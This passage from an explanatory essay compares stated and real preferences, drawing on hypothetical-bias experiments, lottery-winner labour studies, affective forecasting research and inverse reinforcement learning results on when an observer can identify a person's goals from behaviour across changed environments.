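The match is close even though the subject is sensitive and people might well have hidden their views. The survey task was also unusually similar to the real one, because in both cases people read a short description and made a decision. As with the blue key, even a perfect match does not show why a feature matters. A voter who favours applicants who speak German well may value the language itself or treat fluency as a sign that someone has settled in.

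There is less evidence about rankings. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found a correlation of 0.89 between survey values and values estimated from market behaviour. Surveys therefore show fairly well which goods people value more on average. But they can get the average ranking right while getting many individuals' rankings wrong, and an assistant that cooks for Alice needs to know her own ranking.

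### Waiting for money and waiting for cigarettes

Hypothetical choices about patience are among those that most closely match real ones. Researchers ask people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, such as $50 today or $60 in a month, and work out how quickly a reward loses value as the delay grows. According to Fitzgerald, a 2022 meta-analysis found no significant difference between these rates for hypothetical and real choices. A 2023 experiment likewise found no significant difference in the average or spread of people's patience. Haghani and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which neither choices nor brain activity differed significantly between real and imaginary money.

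Hypothetical and real choices don't match for every reward. When smokers chose between cigarettes now and more cigarettes later, they were less patient if they might really get the cigarettes. The same experiment found no such difference for money. A craving may be harder to imagine than a sum of money, so hypothetical questions may work worst for the desires people feel most strongly in the moment.

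Fitzgerald also warns against reading too much into results that are "not significant", since a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. And even if people show similar patience on average in real and hypothetical choices, a change in circumstances could affect the two differently.

### Money against someone else's pain

Moral choices have produced some of the largest gaps. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each, which they could spend to protect a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, spending £1 stopped the shock, spending less weakened it, and spending nothing left it at full strength. At the end, a random draw could multiply any money left by up to ten. Each person had met the stranger, felt a mild shock and watched the stranger's hand react on video. In fact, the stranger was working with the researchers,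 who had recorded the videos beforehand.

People kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do, and their answers implied keeping £1.53. Of 88 others asked to predict the result, 74% expected people to do less harm when the choice was real.

The size of the gap is partly due to the format of the choice. People with real money could compromise, for example by spending 40p a round to weaken the shocks. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it at the other person's expense. The average amount kept there, £1.53, is almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 people kept everything and the rest kept nothing. Many who chose to protect the stranger might have compromised if they had been given the option.

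The researchers then tested three richer versions in which the money and the shocks were still imaginary. One used a longer description, and another took people through all 20 rounds on a computer. The last also had them meet the stranger and feel the sample shock, as in the real experiment. People kept more money in each successive version, and in the last they kept about as much as people with real money.

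This suggests that hypothetical choices can be realistic if the situation is vivid enough. Format may again explain some of the improvement, because the two most realistic versions let people compromise in every round. The closest match also comes from comparing groups of 15 and 20 people, so the study could have missed a difference of a few pounds. Doubts about the shocks may also have affected the real experiment, since people who suspected they were fake had no reason to pay. The researchers excluded four people with serious doubts, and those who believed most firmly that the shocks were real kept a similar amount, £11.75.

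An observer who read only the short written answers would conclude that these people put a stranger's comfort far above money, but their behaviour shows that they cared about both. People do not always describe themselves as better than they are, however. In another study that Haghani and colleagues mention, people cheated less on a maths task than they had predicted.

### One mouse or five

Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version of the trolley problem with mice. A student entered a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of the 192 students who faced this choice in the room, 16% did not press the button. Of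 the 83 who only read about it, 34% said they would not press it.

One or two weeks earlier, the students who faced the cages had judged ten written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their judgments did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button (odds ratio 1.35, where 1 means no relationship). Among the students who only read about the mice, similar judgments did predict their answers (odds ratio 2.14). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

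That conclusion is too strong. Evans and Brandt (2019) point out in a commentary, *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, that the two odds ratios did not differ significantly. Bostyn and Roets (2019) reply in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the experiment with the cages had a 97% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. So a relationship that strong is unlikely, but a weaker one may well exist.

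The experiment shows that the two groups behaved differently, and that judgments about killing people poorly predict whether someone will shock a mouse. But the design also leaves out the most useful comparison, which is whether a student who said "I'd press the button" would have pressed it, because nobody answered the question about the mice and then faced the cages.

The students were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. Most were still very uncomfortable, however, and excluding the 12 who were certain there would be no shock did not change the conclusions. It is unclear whether mice can stand in for people. Bostyn and colleagues argue that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders, but this is debatable.

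The students' answers to the written dilemmas did predict how they felt. Those who had approved of sacrificing one to save several had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable. Their answers may have reflected something they cared about, even though it did not change what they did. If so, failing to predict behaviour does not prove that an answer was wrong about a person's values.

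Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that earlier experiments compared real and hypothetical versions. One of them, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), tested the effect of a feature of the situation as well as the overall response. People judged whether someone in a small game show should press a button. When the researchers staged the show, more people said yes if that person was a player than if they were an audience member. When people only read about the show, more said yes if the person was an audience member. The effect of the person's role therefore reversed between the real and hypothetical settings, and this kind of mismatch matters most for telling ends from means.

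### Choices in a virtual world

Virtual reality, like the simulated building, lets people act, but usually for imaginary stakes. Bostyn and colleagues mention several studies in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than on paper. People's choices shifted in the same direction when the dilemma involved real mice, which suggests that virtual reality brings answers closer to real behaviour. But Bostyn and colleagues knew of no study that had compared choices in virtual reality with choices in a real version of the same dilemma.

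A shopping experiment by Fang and colleagues in 2021, the third that Fitzgerald reanalysed, did include such a check. People chose between two strawberry yogurts or neither, at four different sets of prices. Some saw photographs, some saw nutritional labels, and others walked through a virtual supermarket. In both the label and supermarket groups, some people had to pay for what they chose. Across the experiment, people were 18 percentage points more likely to buy a yogurt when they didn't have to pay.

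Fitzgerald asked whether being in the virtual shop affected purchases differently when the money was real. That difference, β₃, also measures whether the gap between real and imaginary purchases was smaller in the virtual shop than outside it. The estimate of β₃ was less than a third of the 18 points and not significantly different from zero. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement, but it found no clear evidence that a realistic shop makes people treat imaginary money as real.

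This seems to conflict with the experiment on electric shocks, where a vivid setting made hypothetical choices match real ones. The results may differ because people found different things hard to imagine. Meeting a stranger and feeling a shock gave people information about the choice that a short description had left out. Shoppers already know what a supermarket is like, and seeing one doesn't remind them that they will miss the money. If this explanation is right, virtual reality should help a person understand what an open door would change, but it won't make them feel the effort of walking back for the key.

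## Do people foresee what they would want after a real change?

Experiments on hypothetical bias leave people's circumstances unchanged. It is harder for people to say what they would want if their circumstances changed. Winning the lottery is one such change. Pollsters have asked Americans for decades whether they would keep working if they won, and enough people have won for researchers to see what winners do.

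### What the lottery question is for

Watching people go to work every morning doesn't show whether they want the pay, the work or both. In the lottery question, they imagine that they no longer need the pay. *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, 2004) sets out the reasoning. If work is only a way to get money and security, a winner should stop working. A winner who carries on must get something else from it, such as a sense of identity or accomplishment.

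This reasoning works only if the prize makes further pay worthless to the winner, and most prizes don't. Suppose a woman's free time is worth 5 to her, her pay is worth 8 and the work itself is worth 4. She works, because 8 + 4 is more than 5. After a moderate win, her pay might be worth only 2. She still works (6 against 5), while someone who gets nothing from the work itself would stop (2 against 5). After a huge win, her pay is worth nothing and she stops too (4 against 5), even though she still gets something from the work itself, like the Alice who enjoys vegetables a little. People who say they would keep working may also be thinking partly of the money.

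A winner who keeps working may also be working as a means to something other than money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who live without paid work or don't need it, and describes Marie Jahoda's theory that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Older people seem to get some of the same benefits from an hour or two of volunteering a week. To find out whether work is a final goal, a pollster would have to ask about a life with plenty of money, status, company and things to do, whereas the usual lottery question covers only money.

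### What people say they would do

| Survey | Imagined money | Would keep working |
|---|---|---|
| National Opinion Research Center, 1980–93 | Enough to live comfortably for life | 73% |
| National Opinion Research Center, 1994–2006 | Enough to live comfortably for life | 68% |
| Gallup, 2004 | $10 million | 55% |
| Gallup, 2013 | $10 million | About two-thirds |
| Kimball and Shapiro, 1994 and 1996 | Current family income, paid again every year for life | Somewhat under half |

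The first two figures come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers* (2011), which reports a study led by the psychologist Scott Highhouse. He says nobody knows why the share fell. Some researchers suspect that people have become more honest about wanting to stop working, and others suspect that fewer people see work as a religious duty.

In three Gallup polls between 1997 and 2005, 39–44% of workers said they would stop working if they won $10 million, but Gallup (2013) found only 31%. Gallup suggests that the 2008 recession made people value having a job more, or that people were getting more of their identity from work. But it also suggests that inflation, taxes and payment by instalments had made $10 million seem like less money. If so, people's wants may not have changed, because they were imagining a smaller prize.

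Kimball and Shapiro (2010), in *Labor Supply*, got the most answers in favour of stopping work, partly because they surveyed Americans aged 50 and over and their spouses, and older people more often say they would stop. Their prize was also easier to picture than $10 million, because it would pay a family exactly what it already lived on. About a fifth of people said they would not change their hours, and the rest said they would work less. When both members of a couple had jobs, one answered for both, so some of the answers are predictions about a spouse.

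### What winners do

Arvey and colleagues wrote to 1,337 people who had won state lotteries in Ohio and Iowa. Of the 1,163 who received the letter, 185 (16%) replied. The researchers excluded people who had retired before they won and questionnaires with missing answers, which left 117 winners with an average prize of $3.63 million. Of these 117, 100 (85.5%) had continued to work. Most of the 117 (63%) had stayed full time with the same employer, while 11% had gone part time there and 10% had started a business.

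The low response rate could easily have biased the result. A winner who still has a job may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about work than one who has quit. The 30 people who replied only after a second mailing resembled the first 155 on almost every measure, which is mildly reassuring but is weak evidence about the 84% who never replied.

Prize size mattered a lot. The winners who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for the 17 who stopped. Arvey and colleagues report a similar pattern in H. Roy Kaplan's earlier 1978 study, in which nearly 80% of the people who had won $1 million had quit, compared with about 25% of those who had won $50,000. Chan and colleagues say that 85–89% of winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies, a far higher share than among Kaplan's $1 million winners.

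Arvey and colleagues also measured *work centrality*, which is how important work is in a person's life. Among winners of large prizes, those who rated work as more central were less likely to have stopped working, but centrality made no difference among winners of small prizes. This fits the arithmetic above, because nearly everyone still needs the pay after a small prize.

But the finding about centrality is fragile. The statistical model used a dozen variables, though only 17 people had stopped working, and centrality had no significant relationship with stopping until the researchers added the other variables. They also measured centrality after the win, in some cases 12 years later. People who have stopped working may come to regard work as unimportant, so their low scores could be a result of stopping rather than a reason for it. The researchers found no link between centrality and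 the size of the prize, which counts slightly against this explanation.

### What the tax records show

Government registers avoid the bias that arises when survey results depend on who replies. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues matched about 200,000 Swedish lottery players to official records of their earnings. They compared people who had the same chance of a large prize but, by luck, won different amounts. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) lowered the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points over the next five years and cut the average working week by 1.3 hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

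*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses tax records for 90,731 American lottery winners of working age and compares each year's winners with people who won later. For every $100,000 of extra wealth, the chance that a winner had a job fell by 3.7 percentage points. This rate can't be applied to jackpots, because the median gain was only about $44,000 after tax and the effect of each extra dollar on work shrinks as prizes grow.

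Winners therefore work less, but many use the money to take time off while keeping their jobs. Chan and colleagues describe Swedish winners who took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or reduced their hours. Gallup's question offers only "continue" or "stop", so it leaves out the most common choice of people who value both their work and time away from it, which is to keep the job but work less.

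### Do the answers match the behaviour?

In Gallup's 2013 poll, 31% of respondents said they would stop working if they won $10 million, while 14.5% of the lottery winners in Arvey's sample did stop. These figures alone don't show that people greatly exaggerate how readily they would stop, because most of Arvey's winners had won far less than $10 million. Those who had won about that much were the most likely to stop.

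To account for differences in prize size, economists can estimate how much less people earn for each extra dollar they receive. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that Swedish lottery winners give up about 8 cents of after-tax earnings over their lifetimes for each dollar they win. They contrast this with an estimate of 37 cents from an earlier version of Kimball and Shapiro's study, which would mean that people overstate the effect more than fourfold.

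The comparison mixes Swedes with Americans, though. Golosov and colleagues find that for each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, American households earn about 50 cents less and pay about 10 cents less tax on their earnings. Their after-tax earnings therefore fall by about 40 cents, close to the 37 cents implied by the answers of Kimball and Shapiro's respondents. The measures are not identical, and the respondents were older than the winners. Still, most of the apparent exaggeration seems to come from comparing Americans with Swedes. Golosov and colleagues found larger effects in the United States than in Europe even on comparable measures.

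A recent European survey used prizes more like the ones people usually win. In *Labor supply response to windfall gains*, Georgarakos, Jappelli and colleagues randomly assigned people an imaginary windfall and asked what they would do. They surveyed around 10,000 people in six euro countries, according to Central Banking's *€25K handouts would not affect labour market*. Windfalls of €25,000 or less made no difference to whether people expected to work, while windfalls of €50,000 to €100,000 made them 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points less likely to expect to work. At the rates from the registers, €100,000 would lower employment by about 1.6 points among Swedish winners and 4.3 among American ones. The imagined effect is between the two, so the answers were realistic, at least as a group.

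Stated and real decisions also depend on some of the same features. Lyons's *$10 Million Question* reports that in Gallup's 2004 poll, 66% of people who were completely satisfied with their jobs said they would keep working, compared with 44% of the less satisfied. In Arvey's study, winners who were satisfied with their jobs were also less likely to stop working. This is the most encouraging match for anyone who wants to separate ends from means, since satisfaction is a rough sign that someone gets more than money from a job. But the winners who had stopped were rating a job they had left, and they may have remembered it as worse than it was.

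The evidence on differences between men and women is less clear. In the same poll, 61% of men and 48% of women said they would continue. Belloc (2025) followed British households and found that large wins cut women's work by 120 hours a year, while wins had no significant effect on men's hours. That is consistent with the poll, but in Sweden women's earnings fell no more than men's.

### The same total, different people

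Even a perfect match between surveys and registers would not show that individuals know what they would do. Suppose 30 out of 100 people say they would stop, and all 100 then win and 30 stop. The 30 who stop may be the same 30 who said they would, in which case everyone was right. But the totals would also match if all 30 came from the 70 who said they would continue, in which case 60 people were wrong and 40 were right.

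To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask people the lottery question and then follow the ones who win. A search found no study that did this. Belloc and Golosov followed the same people before and after their wins, but had only records of work and earnings. Arvey and colleagues questioned winners only afterwards. Big winners are so rare that researchers would have to question an enormous number of lottery players to include a few who later win. Inheritances are much more common, and Kimball and Shapiro's respondents belong to a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, so researchers could check whether those who said they would quit were quicker to retire when they inherited money.

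Such a study would also have to separate two errors. A woman may misjudge what she would do, for example by saying she would quit and then staying in her job. She may instead misjudge what she would come to value, by quitting as she said she would and then missing the work. In Arvey's sample, 6% of winners had stopped working for a while and then started again. Some of them may have made the second error, while others may only have wanted a long holiday. Someone who makes the first error may still know what she wants, but the second error means that she either gave the observer a wrong account of her goals or has acquired new ones since.

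### "I would have said something"

Experiments on harassment and racism have found some of the largest errors in people's predictions of their own behaviour. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001), Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. Of these women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then staged job interviews in which 25 women faced the same questions, and none refused to answer.

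Women who imagined the interview mostly expected to be angry and hardly ever expected to be afraid, but more women in the real interviews reported fear than anger. Fear makes it harder to challenge an interviewer, and the women in the real interviews also thought a job was at stake. The women who imagined the interview probably overlooked both the fear and the risk of losing the job.

They wrongly predicted what they would do, but they may still have been right about what they wanted. A woman who says she would refuse to answer is telling us that she wants interviewers to treat her with respect. If she later answers politely because she is frightened and needs the job, she still wants that respect. An observer who ignored her prediction and looked only at her behaviour would make a worse mistake than hers by concluding that she didn't mind the questions.

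*Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues, 2009) reports a more troubling gap between predicted and actual reactions. None of the 120 participants was Black. Some of them waited in a room with a Black man and a white man, both working for the researchers. The Black man lightly bumped the white man's knee on his way out of the room, and in some sessions the white man then made a racist remark. Afterwards, the participant had to choose one of the two men as a partner for a word task. Other participants only learned about these events and predicted how they would react.

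Seventeen percent of the people who predicted their reaction to a racist remark said they would choose the white man, but 63% of those who heard one chose him. The people who imagined the scene also expected to be very upset, while those who heard the remark reported little distress.

Fear explains less in this case, because nobody's job depended on the choice of partner. People in the room may have been hiding their distress, but later results from Karmali, Kawakami and Page-Gould (2017) make that less likely. They measured physical reactions and performance on a test of concentration. People who had heard a remark showed signs of paying attention to it but not of being threatened by it, and they did better on the test than people who had imagined it. So some of the people who predicted that they would reject the white man may have been wrong about how much they cared, as well as about how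 they would act. Or they may have cared about racism in general but failed to apply that concern to an awkward moment with a stranger.

Both experiments compare different people, as the lottery studies do. Woodzicka and LaFrance can still be fairly sure that many women would have been wrong, because a majority predicted something that nobody did. In the other experiment, if the two groups were alike, the gap between 17% and 63% means that at least 46% of people would have chosen differently from what they predicted, but we can't tell which people.

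### Forecasts of feeling

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an *affective forecast*. Many studies have found an *impact bias*, meaning that people expect events to affect their feelings more strongly or for longer than they do. This bias could easily distort answers to "what if" questions, since people often decide what they would want by imagining how they would feel.

Illness is a striking example. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 49 healthy people and 49 people with kidney failure, who spent hours every week connected to a machine that cleaned their blood. For a week, handheld computers prompted everyone at random moments to record their mood. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, though the healthy people had expected life on dialysis to be much more miserable.

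Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that much of the impact bias comes from how researchers word their questions. Before an election, for example, researchers ask people how they will feel if their candidate loses, and people predict their feelings about the loss. After the election, researchers ask the same people how they feel in general, and their answers also reflect other things in their lives. The two answers differ even if the forecast was right. When Levine and colleagues asked people afterwards how they felt about the event itself, the earlier forecasts were fairly accurate.

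Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out relevant studies and misclassified others, and that the bias appears even when people understand the question. A later paper by Lench, Levine and colleagues, *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019), supports part of each position. They surveyed 643 students before and after they received an exam grade, and 706 Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted quite well how intensely they would feel about the event, but were worse at predicting how often they would have those feelings and what their general mood would be.

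This suggests that people can say how much something matters to them when they think about it, but can't predict how much they will think about it. The first kind of knowledge is more useful for a question about final goals. Someone who says losing an election would be terrible may be right about what they want, even if they spend most of the following month in a good mood.

The dialysis study is less open to Levine's criticism, because it asked about everyday mood in both cases. But mood is only one measure of how well a life is going. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas used German and British surveys that followed the same people for years, and found that when people became disabled, their satisfaction with life fell and on average did not recover much. Similarly, Chan and colleagues cite research in which unemployed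 people were much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, although their daily moods were about as good. A healthy person who dreads disability, or a worker who dreads unemployment, may therefore misjudge what their mood would be but still be right that they would lack something they value.

Wanting something is also different from expecting it to improve one's mood. A kidney patient may want a transplant so that she can travel or stop depending on dialysis. She could accept a forecast that the transplant would not make her any happier and still want it. Similarly, many people would refuse a lifetime of pleasant experiences in Nozick's experience machine.

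Patients waiting for a transplant are one of the few groups researchers can question before a large change that many of them will go through. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues did this in *Mispredicting and Misremembering* (2008). A year after a successful transplant, patients reported a better quality of life, but the improvement was smaller than they had predicted. They also remembered their life before the transplant as worse than they had described it at the time. Researchers who want to know whether lottery winners foresaw their own decisions should therefore collect predictions in advance, because winners may not remember accurately how they felt about their jobs.

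## Is behaviour under real change a reliable standard?

The comparisons so far have used what people do as the standard for judging what they say, and there are good reasons for this. A person who really goes back for the key has to walk the extra four steps, so exaggerating takes effort. People in a real situation also don't have to imagine missing details. Someone who faced a real experience machine could find out whether their family was already inside. And people don't need to understand their own motives to act on them. If vegetables stopped being healthy, Alice could switch to ice cream without ever asking herself why she used to eat vegetables.

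Still, behaviour reveals a final goal only if the environments differ in the right way and the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. Mathematicians have worked out the first condition in detail, but the second causes most of the difficulty in inferring real people's goals.

### How different must two environments be?

In a single environment, an observer can move value from an end to a means without changing any prediction. On account A, the treasure is worth 10 and the key is worth nothing in itself. A second account gives the agent 5 for entering the room with the key and 5 for the treasure, and takes away 5 if the agent stops inside without the treasure. While the door is locked, both accounts predict the same choices everywhere, and the full trip is worth 2 on each. When the door is open, the straight walk is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on the second account and the detour is worth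 2. The second account therefore predicts that the agent will fetch the key, whereas account A predicts that the agent will leave it behind.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a second environment removes this freedom. They assume that people usually, but not always, take the better action. Every reward function that fits such behaviour in one environment then has the form

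r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β × (average of v over the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, λ measures how random their choices are, and β is the discount factor. Any choice of the numbers v(s) gives a reward function that fits equally well, so an environment with 100 states leaves 100 numbers free.

A second environment gives another formula, with its own probabilities and its own arbitrary v. If the person wants the same things in both environments, the two formulas must give the same r for every state and action. Setting them equal gives linear equations with two unknowns per state. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward function, apart from an added constant, if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This rank means that the equations settle all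 the unknowns except one.

Many pairs of environments meet the rank condition. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. In a grid of 100 squares, it was enough for the agent's moves to go astray 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

No number of environments is enough to identify the reward function if the state includes something nobody can influence, such as the weather. A person may love sunshine for its own sake, but if nothing they do affects how much they get, their choices won't reveal this preference. An observer can still predict what the person will do in similar conditions. In a windy grid with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward function from four agents facing different mixtures of winds, yet the function they recovered still produced the right behaviour under a new mixture. The missing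 preference for sunshine would matter if a machine could move the person somewhere sunnier.

The rank condition is also all or nothing, which makes it misleading when data are limited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, where the agent prefers the second. Its actions have no effect on where it goes next in one environment, and one action has a tiny effect in the other. The rank condition holds however tiny that effect is. But the opposite reward function, which favours the first state, fits the behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. A machine that learned this function would leave the better state at every opportunity in an environment where its actions had a larger effect.

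Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle, θ. The reward functions that fit each environment form something like a line, and the two lines cross at the true function. If they cross at a wide angle, a small error leaves the observer close to the truth, but if they are nearly parallel, the same error can lead far away from it. Their upper limit on the loss in a new environment is proportional to

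(error in fitting the observed behaviour) / sin²(θ/2)

This limit is about 33 times as high at 10 degrees as at 60 degrees. It describes the worst case, and they concede that its constants tend to be large, but their simulations followed the same pattern. They observed one agent in a north wind and another in an east wind. As the winds got stronger, the two environments differed more and the learned rewards worked better in a south wind.

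An open door can be almost useless for the same reason. If the key lies on the direct route to the treasure, agents of types A and B will both pass it and can pick it up without a detour.

### Who chooses the changes?

The order of the changes matters as well. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a person who has the same preferences in every task, unknown to the learner, while each task adds a known reward. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can search for the value of each state much as in Amin and Singh's earlier procedure, but it varies a bonus for staying in the state instead of the odds of a gamble. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, four tasks are enough, however many states there are.

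Matters are very different when the tasks arrive in an arbitrary order. In this version a machine proposes how to behave, and the person corrects it when the proposal is bad enough. Amin and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

corrections, where d is the number of unknown rewards and ε is the loss the person will tolerate. With ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. This is a ceiling for the worst case, but they also show that no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d.

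A machine that makes few mistakes may still have learned little about what the person wants. If it meets the same locked door every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration without learning whether the person values the key itself or only wants to open the door. Most real changes in people's lives are similarly uninformative, because events such as illness and redundancy are not arranged to separate means from ends and usually change many things at once.

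Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much choosing environments deliberately can help a system learn an expert's reward function. Their system keeps a range of candidate reward functions and picks the environment where its best compromise between them would do worst. In one test, a simulated expert walked to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. After two walks in each of three chosen mazes, the system located all three goals. A single maze revealed only the nearest goal, and randomly generated mazes also left some undiscovered.

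The researchers then tested each method on four harder control tasks in unseen environments. Every method had 50 demonstrations. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Method | Maze with continuous movement | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Learned reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
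| Learned reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied behaviour, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing the environments gave higher scores than picking them at random in two tasks and similar scores in the other two. Learning from a single environment usually scored lower than either. In Swimmer, unlike in the other tasks, the copied behaviour worked well under every tested change to gravity and the swimmer's body. When one way of behaving suits all the environments, an observer can do well by copying it without knowing its purpose.

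*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger reduction in the number of demonstrations needed. Its method chose among 100 mazes by estimating how much information each would add. It did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as uninformative. In the newer paper's model, an agent that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it values all the reachable squares equally. That inference is fine for a simulated agent, but it may fail for a person, who might search for a gap in the wall or sit down and wait.

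The same paper proves that some error remains, however many demonstrations the learner sees, if none of the available environments provides evidence about the relevant difference. People who can observe only one environment must therefore make an assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) transfers a reward function from one version of a sepsis simulator to another. The observed behaviour doesn't determine the average reward in each state under a reference behaviour, so the method requires this average to be fixed in advance. The method then makes the result less sensitive to errors in estimating the old rewards. But an assumption that makes no difference in the old environment can change the best behaviour in the new one, and better statistical methods can't establish whether the assumption was right.

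### Mistakes, habits and constraints

Rolland and colleagues admit that real people do not follow their idealized model, but small departures from it need not be serious. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that their guarantees still hold if the expert falls short of the best behaviour, with an extra error that depends on how far short it falls, and the 2026 maze study shows the same for its own guarantees. This is much more reassuring about people who slip occasionally than about people who are consistently wrong about one thing.

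A false belief about the door misleads observers who rely on behaviour as well as those who rely on labels. If someone unlocked the door overnight and told nobody, an agent of type A would still fetch the key. Similarly, if vegetables stopped benefiting Alice's health, she might not notice for years. A counterfactual question is better than a real change in this respect because it states the new fact. An observer can try to infer beliefs as well as preferences, which is the subject of Rawat and Rust's review, but must then estimate more unknowns from the same behaviour.

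Behaviour alone cannot establish what a person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann point out that, in every environment, behaviour that fits a competent person with one set of wants also fits a perfectly incompetent person with the opposite wants. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because "wants the treasure and is good at getting it" is hardly simpler than "hates the treasure and is terrible at avoiding it". Everyone rejects the second description because of what they already know about people, and what people say is part of that knowledge. If someone fetches a useless key and then mutters "I forgot it was open", the observer learns something from the remark that the walk didn't show.

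Habit is harder to recognize, since the person may know that the door is open. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up a useless key in much this way. Habit could also mislead an observer of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a familiar route feels like a penalty of 5. An agent of type A gains only 4 by skipping the key, so it keeps fetching the key, and the observer wrongly concludes that the key is worth more than 4 in itself. If the penalty halves every week, the agent will change its route after a week. An observer should therefore give people time to adjust before drawing conclusions.

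Constraints cause errors when the observer describes the environment wrongly. A man who inherits money and keeps his job may love his work, or he may have debts that nobody knows about. If the observer knows about the debts, they count as part of the environment and do not distort the inference. The women who answered every question in Woodzicka and LaFrance's staged interviews seemed free to refuse, but only to an observer who left out their fear and what they thought was at stake.

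### When the change alters the goal

Giving people time to adjust has a drawback, because their wants may change while the observer waits. Suppose Alice gets 4 units of value from enjoying vegetables and 4 from their effect on her health, while ice cream is worth 3 to her. A researcher gives her a pill with the same health benefits as vegetables. She should keep eating vegetables, since her enjoyment of them is still worth more than ice cream. But if the pill also makes them taste bitter, her enjoyment might fall to 1. She would switch to ice cream, and the researcher would conclude that she had eaten vegetables only for her health.

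Taking the pill away would not reveal the mistake, because Alice would go back to vegetables for her health whether or not she had ever enjoyed them. Asking her before she took the pill might have worked better, because she would have answered according to the tastes she had then. Alice's behaviour after the change is good evidence of what she wants by that point, but the researcher wanted to know what she wanted before it.

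The identification results all assume that a person's wants don't change with the environment. Amin and colleagues assume that private wants stay the same across tasks. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person while their environment changes, but only if the reward function stays fixed. If it doesn't, their two formulas describe different functions, and an observer can't justify setting them equal. The observer may at least be able to detect the problem. A grid with 100 states and four actions gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns, so if the person's wants have changed, the equations will usually contradict each other. The contradiction doesn't show whether the cause is a new want, a habit or a false belief.

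Some methods allow rewards to vary over time but make other assumptions. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods either assumed that rewards drift in a particular way or needed the number of distinct phases in advance. The paper instead uses *priors* (assumptions made before seeing the data) that favour rewards with a simple structure, such as ones that seldom change. It tests this approach in grid worlds. Assuming that rewards seldom change seems reasonable for tastes in food, but it is least safe just after a large change in someone's life, which is when an observer would most like to use it.

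### Estimating from both at once

Answers and behaviour are unreliable in different ways, so combining them makes sense. Transport economists have done this for decades, because real journeys can't show how many people would use a train that doesn't exist yet. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed one method in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). They applied it to how commuters travel and concluded that stated intentions help to predict behaviour if researchers correct for the biases and errors in what people say.

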